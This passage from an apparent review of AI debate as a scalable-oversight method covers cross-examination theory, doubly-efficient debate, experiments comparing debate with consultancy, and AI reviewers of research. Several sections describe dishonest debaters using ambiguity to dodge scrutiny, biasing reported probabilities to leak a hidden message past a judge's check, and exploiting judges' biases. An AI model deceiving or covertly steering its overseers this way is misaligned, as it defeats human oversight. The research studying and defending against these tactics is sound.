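In the prime example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means. The copy answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10, which makes the claim of two primes false. The honest debater attacks that claim and shows the judge the definition. If the copy's definition had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. If different copies gave different definitions, the honest debater could show the judge the contradiction.

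The copy cannot choose the convenient meaning because it doesn't know which part of the argument will be attacked. If it answers at random, repeated questions will reveal that. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle every detail of its argument at the start, including ones it never writes down. Barnes told Filan that she first considered making debaters list in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been impossibly long. Questioning a copy gets the same commitment, but only the claims that someone asks about have to be stated.

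In the chatbot debate, the opponent could take a copy of the generator from just after it stated the fall to 3% and ask that copy whether a refusal counts as deceptive. The opponent would know from either answer which half of the argument to attack.

There is some experimental evidence that commitment helps, though it comes from a much simpler game. Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which digit a handwritten image showed. Both programs saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels that they revealed. The honest program won more often when the liar had to name a false digit at the start:

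| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Nobody asked questions in this game, so it measures the value of making a liar stick to one story, not of cross-examination. For the physics debates, Barnes and colleagues report only that cross-examination seemed promising in several examples, without giving a success rate.

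### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also raises the theoretical limit on what a debate can settle. Without it, perfect debate can settle only problems in PSPACE, because a computer with enough memory to hold one transcript could work through every possible debate in turn and determine who would win.

Barnes and colleagues describe the obstacle as a formal version of ambiguity. Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a long computation whose memory is too large to describe in the transcript. The dishonest debater can give only a vague description of the memory at the halfway point. No single set of details would both follow correctly from the start and lead to the false result, but the dishonest debater can fill in details that do the first if the opponent attacks the first half of the computation, and different details that do the second if the opponent attacks the second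 half.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask copies of the dishonest debater from the start of the debate for single bits of the computation's memory. If the copies answer consistently, their answers form a complete record of the computation, even though nobody writes it out. Since the result is false, that record must contain a wrong step. The honest debater steers the dispute to that step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to check. If the dishonest debater changes one of those bits at the last moment, the honest debater asks the early copies for it and shows the judge the contradiction.

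Cross-examination lets the judge settle a dispute about an object far too large to read. This extends debate to NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer could check in exponential time, even if those solutions are exponentially long. NEXP contains all of PSPACE and is probably larger.

The argument depends on each debater knowing everything the other knows. To find the wrong step, the honest debater must be able to predict how copies of its opponent will answer, and how often they will give each answer if their answers vary. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption by making both debaters copies of the same model. Irving and colleagues had suggested going further by letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. But even identical models might not know the same things if they work on different parts of the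 problem. There is even less reason to expect shared knowledge when the generator and the examiner are different models.

The argument also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes told Filan that this assumption is unreasonable and that she had become more worried about it. If an argument in the debate is too large for either debater to check, the honest one can no longer identify what to question.

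### What could go wrong

Barnes and colleagues suspect that their version of the game has no equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. A dishonest debater wants to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, which is difficult because they are all the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are identical, partners lose if their moves differ, and nobody can plan in secret. If partners can predict each other, their opponents can predict them too, but if they choose at random, their moves often differ. Training on such a game might never reach stable strategies.

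A dishonest debater might also succeed without winning, by delaying or confusing the debate until the judge cannot decide. Barnes and colleagues concede that cross-examination could create new ways to do this. Barnes told Filan that forced draws worry her as much as dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.

Evasive answers are another risk. If a copy replies that a question is "framed in the wrong way", the honest debater can show the judge that reply whenever the opponent later relies on the point. Barnes and colleagues expect this to help but think a mix of evasion and inconsistency may still defeat the method.

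The judge's instructions could also cause trouble during training. The judge is told to assume that at least one debater is completely honest, so a single clear lie loses the debate. If both debaters lie, as they might early in training, a judge following this rule may not reward the more honest one, and neither model would learn to be somewhat more honest.

Testing cross-examination on people is awkward because nobody can copy a person to answer questions as they would have in an earlier round. One substitute lets a debater who gets an unexpected answer return to the earlier round, make the opponent commit to an answer, and replay the debate from there. This relies on good faith, since a debater about to lose could go back repeatedly.

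The other substitute uses teams of two, with one member debating while the other waits outside. Suppose Anna suspects that Ben's answer depends on what happened later in the debate. Ben's partner then reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question. Anna's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, then guesses which answer came from Ben's partner. Anna's team wins if the guess is right. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version. One weakness is that a team expecting to lose could make a challenge without grounds, since a blind guess would be right half the time.

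### When people disagree about a step

In the PSPACE and NEXP results, the honest debater can use unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) wanted a debate that the honest side can win without doing much more work than the task requires, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. They also wanted the judge to do far less work than either debater. They call a debate that meets both conditions "doubly efficient".

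In the simplest version of debate with cross-examination, one debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the computation, with or without cross-examination. But with cross-examination, the judge's working time no longer grows with the amount of memory the computation uses.

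That version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. In research they often don't, for example when they decide whether a study is flawed or an answer is deceptive. Irving and colleagues had already noticed that in debates about random steps, a dishonest debater could choose outcomes that were each plausible but together led to an extremely unlikely result.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve this by letting neither side choose the outcomes. In their example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out those with clear flaws in their methods. One debater carries out the review and the other watches for errors. Each decision about a study then works like this:

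1. The reviewing debater reports a probability, say 0.75, that a person would find a clear flaw in the study.
2. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.3.
3. If the result is no greater than the reported probability, the study counts as flawed. Since 0.3 is below 0.75, this one does.
4. The watching debater can stop the debate and dispute the 0.75. Otherwise, the review continues.
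5. If the watching debater stops the debate, the judge asks many people about that one study. The reviewing debater wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 0.75, and loses if it is not.

If the watching debater never objects, the judge accepts the review's conclusion. The copies serve a different purpose here than in the prime example, since nobody compares their answers for contradictions. As long as one of the two numbers is random and independent of the other, the result is also random, so a dishonest debater cannot arrange a run of convenient outcomes.

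The judge's workload depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in opinion. Suppose the share of people who say yes shifts by at most one percentage point on every question. If the probability of the final conclusion then always shifts by less than *K* percentage points, the task is "*K*-Lipschitz". The number of human judgements needed grows with the square of *K*. If a conclusion depends on a long chain of borderline decisions, *K* can be about as large as the number of steps, and the protocol then doesn't reduce the judge's work.

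Even with a small *K*, the fixed number of judgements can be large. With *K* = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge must detect an error of 1/600 in the reported probability, which takes about 20 million human answers to one question. This figure is not an estimate of how many answers would be needed in practice, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, and a version they checked by computer uses different ones. But it does show that the theorem is far from a procedure a journal could adopt.

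The theorem guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise that to about 98%.

The protocol accounts for disagreement among human raters, but not for errors that most of them share. If most raters overlook a real flaw in a caffeine study, a debater who correctly predicts their opinion wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to deal with questions that people get wrong. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that a person with enough time could check the whole argument.

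### What else the judge learns

Even when the judge reaches the right verdict, the winning debater has influenced which evidence the judge read. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater proves that the bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict and also forms a view about the cause, which nobody debated.

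Holland and colleagues mathematically analyze a debater in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol that estimates each probability honestly, then raises it slightly if some hidden hypothesis is true or lowers it slightly if the hypothesis is false. If the shift is small enough, an honest opponent almost never has grounds to object, and the debater's chance of winning barely changes. One shift reveals almost nothing, but the information about the hypothesis that the judge could extract from the transcript grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift, until it levels off.

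The leak can be slow. With *K* = 1, the shift must stay below 1/2400, or about 0.04 percentage points. The information would then level off after roughly six million rounds, ignoring a constant factor that the theorem leaves unspecified. Holland and colleagues did not test any models, and they measure what the transcript contains, not whether a judge would notice or believe it. A debater using ordinary language can choose among many true statements, so steering the judge is probably much easier than in the formal protocol.

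The proposed defence lets the opponent claim that the debater's reports have leaned in one direction over the last *N* rounds, as well as dispute a single probability. The judge compares those reports with human answers and averages the differences, keeping track of whether each report was too high or too low. Random errors tend to cancel out in the average but a steady shift does not, so the judge can use a limit √*N* times stricter for the average than for a single report, or ten times stricter over 100 rounds.

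Holland and colleagues prove that a debater whose steady shift is large enough for the check to detect wins at most one time in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The check has to span 256 rounds for the guarantee to cover the largest shift that was safe under the old rules. Covering a shift half that size takes 1,024 rounds, and the judge has to collect human answers for every one.

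The check works only against a steady shift. A debater that alternated between reporting too high and too low would keep the average shift near zero, and a reader who knew the pattern could still recover the hidden message. In a debate like the one about the bridge, the judge would have nothing to average if the debaters argued in plain language without reporting probabilities.

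## Do judges reach the truth more often after a debate than after questioning a single model?

Judges usually reach the truth more often after a debate than after questioning a single model, but the advantage is clearest in experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. When judges and debaters have the same information, judges often do about as well answering alone. Barnes and colleagues proposed a form of debate in which debaters can question earlier copies of their opponents, but none of these experiments allowed that.

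### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Kenton and colleagues describe two early studies, both from 2022, in which people debated questions about long texts for one or two turns. The debates did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues then tried longer debates with experienced debaters, using hard multiple-choice questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. The debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only the short passages they quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Because the stories are fiction, judges could rarely answer from general knowledge.

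Nineteen people took part, twelve of them from New York University's debate team. Each question came with the right answer and a plausible wrong one. Each consultant defended one of the two answers, chosen at random, and had twice as much space per round as a debater. Judges could ask questions in both formats and lost a little of their score for every extra round.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies averaged 4. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the consultancies started months after the debates and the group of debaters had changed by then.

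The judges' mistakes suggest why debate did better. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, although in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked something useful. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled consultants to hide evidence better and more skilled honest debaters to overlook less of it, so debate's lead should grow as consultants and debaters become more skilled.

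When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less of the story than people did and often repeated itself. As a consultant, it also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Current models are far more capable, so this result is weak evidence about them.

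Khan and colleagues used the same kind of question in 2024, with language models as debaters and both models and people as judges. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and stronger debaters made them more accurate still. In consultancy, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Confirmation bias*.

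### What the hidden text contributes

When the judge can't read the source, a debater can help just by quoting it, as with the mislabelled answers in the chatbot example. When the judge already has the source, a debate helps only if the debaters notice something in it that the judge would miss.

Kenton and colleagues tested both situations, using nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone had the same information. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants, and four models of different strengths acted as judges. Each judge also answered the questions without help, which shows whether debate made its answers more accurate.

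Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Compared with the judge answering alone, the results were less impressive:

| Judge | Debate when the article is hidden | Debate when everyone has the same text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better than answering alone | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

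Even on the hidden-article tasks, every judge did best when it read the article itself, so a debate is a poor substitute for a source the judge can read. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their judges were at a disadvantage in debates because developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly. They suggest training models to judge debates and testing human judges.

Elasky and colleagues found a similar limit on coding and logic tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises this result as showing that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Someone could check this condition before using debate on research claims by giving the debaters and the judge claims with known flaws and seeing who finds more of the flaws.

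### How much rebuttal adds

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer, and each side can attack the other's case. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, separated the effects of these two differences. They trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to persuade a judge of answers to questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts, asked no questions in any format.

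| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| One consultant's case (single consultancy) | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged (ensembled consultancy) | 72% |
| Both cases together, written without sight of each other (double consultancy) | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could answer the other | 77% |

Judges were nine points more accurate after debate than after single consultancy, and seven of those points came from hearing both cases. Rebuttal may not explain the other two, because the debaters had trained in debates and the consultants had not. Judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant loss of accuracy when they cut debates from three rounds to one.

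In these experiments, the opposing debater helped mainly by presenting the other side. Its criticism made little measurable difference, which weakens the idea that it works as an examiner. Criticism from better debaters might help more. In the 2023 experiment, judges gave GPT-4 only 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters.

As the debaters learned to win, judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points and the debaters quoted 96% more of the story. The consultants also became more persuasive, and the judge agreed with them about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but accuracy did not improve. By the end of training, 98% of the text the consultants quoted in their second speech was repeated from their first.

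The evidence is mixed on whether judges become less accurate as consultants get stronger. Accuracy fell in Khan and colleagues' experiments, and it was lower with human consultants (74%) than with GPT-4 (80%), but Arnesen and colleagues found no clear trend. They suggest that Khan and colleagues' judge was too agreeable, since it sided with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time.

### Consultants who are wrong half the time

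All the consultancy results so far come from consultants who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A real generator is usually right more often than that. Let *q* be how often the consultant is right, *h* the judge's accuracy when it is right, and *d* the judge's accuracy when it is wrong. Then

judge accuracy = *q*·*h* + (1 − *q*)·*d*.

In the terms used earlier, *d* is the recall and 1 − *h* is the share of true claims that the judge wrongly rejects.

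In the 2023 experiment with human consultants, dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so *d* is 0.60. Overall accuracy with consultants was 74% with *q* at 0.5, so *h* must be about 0.88. Debate accuracy was 84%, and it should stay there whichever side the generator is on, because the judge always hears both sides. The table shows what happens if only *q* changes.

| Consultant is right | Judge accuracy, consultancy | Judge accuracy, debate | Accuracy from accepting every claim | False share of accepted claims, consultancy | False share of accepted claims, debate |
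| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | 74% | 84% | 50% | 31% | 16% |
| 75% of the time | 81% | 84% | 75% | 13% | 6% |
| 90% of the time | 85% | 84% | 90% | 5% | 2% |

Consultancy is as accurate as debate once the consultant is right more than about 86% of the time. If the consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge would be even more accurate by accepting every claim. But the claims that pass a debate are less than half as likely to be false.

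The formula also shows how much accuracy an agreeable judge loses under the usual design. If a judge agrees with the consultant 90% of the time and the consultant is wrong half the time, the judge can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it accepts every right answer. The same judge could reach 92% with a consultant that is right 90% of the time. The fall in accuracy with stronger consultants therefore depends partly on how often the experimenters made them lie.

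In practice, *h* and *d* probably won't stay fixed. A judge who knows that the consultant is usually right will trust it more. A consultant that chooses its own answer will also tend to make its mistakes on harder questions, where the judge needs the most help.

Kenton and colleagues examined this second effect with open consultancy, in which the model defends the answer it prefers. They reused the existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The model preferred the right answer on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

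Judges were about equally likely to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their verdicts did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose the consultant is right 84% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. The judge is then right 77% of the time, but 16% of the accepted answers are false, the same share as among all the consultant's answers.

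In "open debate", one debater defends the answer it prefers and the other must argue against it. Judges caught many more wrong answers this way, but also rejected more right ones. On hidden-article tasks, their overall accuracy was lower than in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and weaker judges did worse in open debate. Whether open debate is worthwhile depends on how much more harm comes from accepting a false claim than from rejecting a true one.

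Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery also object to assigned consultancy as a baseline in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols*. According to Recchia and colleagues, the paper proposes measuring how well a protocol rewards truth-telling over deception. A simple version of this measure is the judge's chance of accepting a true answer minus the chance of accepting a false one, or *h* + *d* − 1. In the human experiment, it was 0.48 for consultancy and 0.68 for debate.

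This difference doesn't depend on *q*, and the half-and-half design measures it, because accuracy at *q* = 0.5 is (*h* + *d*)/2. So the usual experiments can show which format better separates true from false answers, provided that assigned lies resemble a model's own mistakes. They don't show how accurate a judge would be with a generator that is usually right.

### A test with 507 people and eight models

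Carro and colleagues ran a much larger test in which the judge lacked expertise rather than access to a text. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and consultants. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments. One pair is about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned them, which held back an existing market. The false one is that the country paid for exploratory research and then gave up because such flights weren't viable.

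Each participant judged only one case and first answered a broader question, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers balanced each group so that about half its members began with the wrong general belief. Participants then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence. They either read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant for three rounds, and then chose again.

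| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence, before and after (out of 100) | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the small decline after consultancy was not. Consultancy corrected about as many people as debate did but misled five times as many. It also raised people's confidence more than debate did, without making them more accurate.

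The two groups' starting accuracy differed by ten points, which makes them harder to compare. After a debate, 53 of 92 people were right, compared with 39 of 80 after a consultancy. If the formats were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The debate group also started below 50%, so some of its members may have improved just by guessing again. The evidence that debate helped people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped more than consultancy.

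Even after a debate, people were wrong 42% of the time. Among those who began with the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, still worse than chance. More confident judgments were more accurate. When Carro and colleagues pooled these judgments with those from group experiments and kept only the ones with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the judgments remained.

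Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on their initial question. The 58.4% was not significantly better than chance, so it is weak evidence that people learned something about the topic beyond the disputed statement.

No subject experts checked the statements. For example, the researchers counted as true the debatable general claim that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A judge who came to agree with the researchers on such a claim may not have moved closer to the truth.

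Carro and colleagues also collected more than 75,000 decisions from model judges, with mixed results:

| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
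| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so a debate could do little to improve their accuracy. Only Claude Sonnet 4 also judged consultancies, and its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. It was not significantly more accurate after debate than after consultancy.

To create judges who were wrong more often, the researchers instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly more towards the belief it had been given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Consultancy moved its accuracy towards the middle, from 92% to 75% with the true belief and from 11% to 21% with the false one, as one would expect if the judge deferred to whichever consultant it heard. But debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy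 from 50% to 60% across both beliefs combined.

These instructions told the model to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason. They are an imperfect substitute for a belief, because a model that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction rather than weighing the arguments badly.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the debaters are somewhat more capable than the judge, but not so far ahead that the judge can't evaluate their arguments. This fits the poor results for Gemma in both studies and the losses when the judge is as strong as the debaters. It fits the results for human judges less easily, since Carro and colleagues consider the capability gap between human judges and the debaters the largest of all. They call the explanation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

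### Who could ask questions

The word "consultancy" covers both questioning and one-sided speeches in these experiments, and most of the debates allowed no questions:

| Experiment | Could the judge question the debaters? | Could the judge question the consultant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michael and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | In one version | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues | No | Yes |
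| Arnesen and colleagues | No | No |
| Carro and colleagues | No | Yes |

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who only read a debate improved, but people who could ask a single model anything did not. Letting the judge question the debaters as well may add little. Khan and colleagues found no improvement from it with either human or model judges, so Kenton and colleagues left it out.

These protocols measure how much it helps a judge to hear an opposing case, sometimes with rebuttals or questions from the judge. They do not test the effect of an examiner who pursues contradictions in front of the judge.

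### How people question a model they expect to be right

In most of these experiments, the judge had no reason to favour either side, but someone reviewing an AI-written paper does, because the generator has already given its answer and is usually competent. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation with 192 people, who each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They could question a GPT-3.5 model before answering. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of the four questions.

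Participants were also advised to cross-examine the model by asking for specific facts before asking for an answer, presenting each option as a separate true-or-false question in a new conversation, and asking for detailed reasoning. After questioning the model, they were right 71% of the time, up from about 56%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's answer.

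The main problem was that people deferred to the model. On average, they started out giving its answer a 53% chance of being right, and ended at 81%. They moved towards its wrong answers as well as its right ones, though not as far. Of the 192 cases in which the model was wrong, people reached the right answer in 72. In 20 of those, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, even though it had given a wrong one when the researchers tested it beforehand. In 40, about a fifth of the 192, people succeeded through skilled questioning: they got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both.

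Half the participants first read arguments for both answers, much like the judges in double consultancy. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it made them shift less towards the model's answer, and they were more accurate when the model was wrong. The last finding comes from an exploratory analysis, but it is consistent with Kenton and colleagues' result that an opposing case helps judges most when the generator has chosen the wrong answer.

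In a second study, people still deferred to a model when they checked its answers by searching online, with or without its guidance on how to do so. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment with more encouraging results, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. They found that the gain probably came partly from people who knew things the chatbot did not. That advantage will shrink as models learn more.

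### Arguments that exploit the judge

An opposing debater can correct some of the judge's errors and exploit others. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested four rhetorical tricks in debates about detective stories, where one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In some versions, one side relied on an early framing of the case, used logical fallacies, added technical-sounding jargon or wrote at greater length. The same trick sometimes helped the true accusation and sometimes the false one.

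The 369 participants each read one debate and could not ask questions. The tricks shifted verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to establish an effect for any single trick. The average is also for tricks that had already shown promise, because Liu and colleagues tested each debate on six language models and kept it only if the trick moved at least one in the intended direction and none in the other.

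Participants were right 63% of the time when the side with the true accusation spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order. However, the study used only four stories, and the true accusation always came first in two of them and second in the other two. The gap could therefore exist because the latter two were harder. A better test would present every story in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with their debates.

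Noticing the manipulation may offer some protection against it. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, while the others chose it 63% of the time. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Better judges may look at physical evidence anyway, so telling others to do so might not help. An experiment could test this for research claims by requiring some judges to open the raw data before they give a verdict.

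### Whether juries help

Adding judges should help if their mistakes are random, but a debater can learn to exploit a mistake they all make. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this "judge hacking" in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*. Carro and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk.

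Carro and colleagues also formed juries by grouping people who had separately read the same debate into 72 sets of three and counting the majority vote in each. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the final figure to 65.3%. Across the three experiments that supplied these votes, individuals were right about 59% of the time after a debate. Three judges with that accuracy and independent errors would reach a correct majority about 63% of the time, close to the 62.5% observed.

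Talking in small groups after reading a debate did not measurably improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Discussion among model judges could make their verdicts less accurate. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a unanimous verdict cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. When the panels did not have to agree, judges who alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for judges who alone held the wrong answer. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy.

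Mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models did better. Discussion raised their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. These judges also had different demographic personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models. Carro and colleagues did not try voting with mixed panels, although voting had worked better than forced agreement in panels of identical models.

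## Has scrutiny by a second model caught errors in real research?

Models have found real errors in published research, but nearly always by critiquing the work without questioning whoever produced it. Few researchers have tested repeated questioning. Cohen and colleagues tried it on trivia, and none of the studies below had an examiner question an AI researcher about its own results. These studies can therefore show whether a second model finds errors in research and what information it needs to find them, but not whether questioning the model that produced the research would find more.

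### Errors planted in clinical trials

The highest detection rate comes from an October 2026 preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. A team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave 15 language models three papers with planted errors in method, such as a flawed procedure for randomising patients. The papers came from a 2008 study in which 607 human reviewers read them without knowing about the errors. According to GeekWeek, a Polish technology site, those reviewers found 27% of the errors. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96%, and the weakest found more than half.

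The reviewers and the models had different tasks, though. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so a reviewer who found one fatal flaw could recommend rejection and stop there. The 27% measures only the errors they chose to report, and they might have found many more if asked for a complete list. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, considers the comparison somewhat unfair because a model continues checking after it finds a fatal flaw. The models could also draw on today's guidelines for clinical trials, some of which were not yet in general use in 2008.

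The models might also have seen the 2008 papers during training, perhaps along with a description of the errors. To rule this out, Rust's team ran a second test on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access to look up the papers. Detection rates reached 99%, so memory probably doesn't explain the high scores.

False alarms are a bigger practical problem. The models still reported flaws in 14–29% of cases where the papers contained no planted errors. If these rates applied to one type of flaw that appears in 10% of papers, and a model found it 96% of the time, the model would correctly flag 96 out of 1,000 papers and wrongly flag 126–261. Only 27–43% of its warnings would be right.

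However, some of those false alarms may have pointed to real flaws. The models also criticised unaltered papers from leading medical journals, most often because the results didn't fully support the conclusions. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether a conclusion goes too far, and so about how many of these warnings were false.

Clinical trials are well suited to this kind of review because they follow strict procedures, and departures from them are easy to spot. Anyone who reads the text closely enough can also find a planted error. Close reading would not reveal the faulty scoring script in the chatbot paper, because the fault leaves no trace in the text.

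### Errors that nobody planted

Models have done much worse on errors that researchers made by accident. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collects 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The papers' authors and human annotators confirmed the errors. No model found more than about 21% of them. The clinical-trials test used newer models, which may explain part of the gap between 21% and 96%, and its errors may have been easier to find, which would explain the rest. Running those newer models on the same 91 errors would show how much each factor matters.

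Models have also had difficulty noticing omissions. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested models on a guideline that lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain. The models were good at recognising properly reported items but couldn't reliably detect missing items or flaws in method. This matters for AI-written papers because selective reporting is a form of omission.

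Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used a language model to look for errors in published AI papers. The model flagged an average of 3.8 objective errors per paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021 and 5.9 in 2025, according to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*. These include mistakes in formulas, calculations and figures. The counts include the model's false alarms and leave out any errors it missed.

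Authors know their own work, so they can better judge whether a reported error is real. In a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 35% said Google's Paper Assistant Tool had identified errors in their manuscripts, and 31% said its feedback led them to run additional experiments before submitting. Nobody independently checked these reports, but they are among the more direct evidence that a model's review catches mistakes in current research.

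Qazinform also describes a case in which a model's predictions led to the discovery of an error, although the model was not being used as a reviewer. Sebastian Pios, a chemist at Zhejiang Lab in China, was using a model to predict boiling points, and its predictions repeatedly differed from the values in a standard reference database. He first assumed the model was wrong, and learned only from the original literature that the error was in the database.

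### How scientists rate AI reviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to assess reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some by the journals' reviewers and some by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. For each criticism, they judged whether the problem existed, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

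| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

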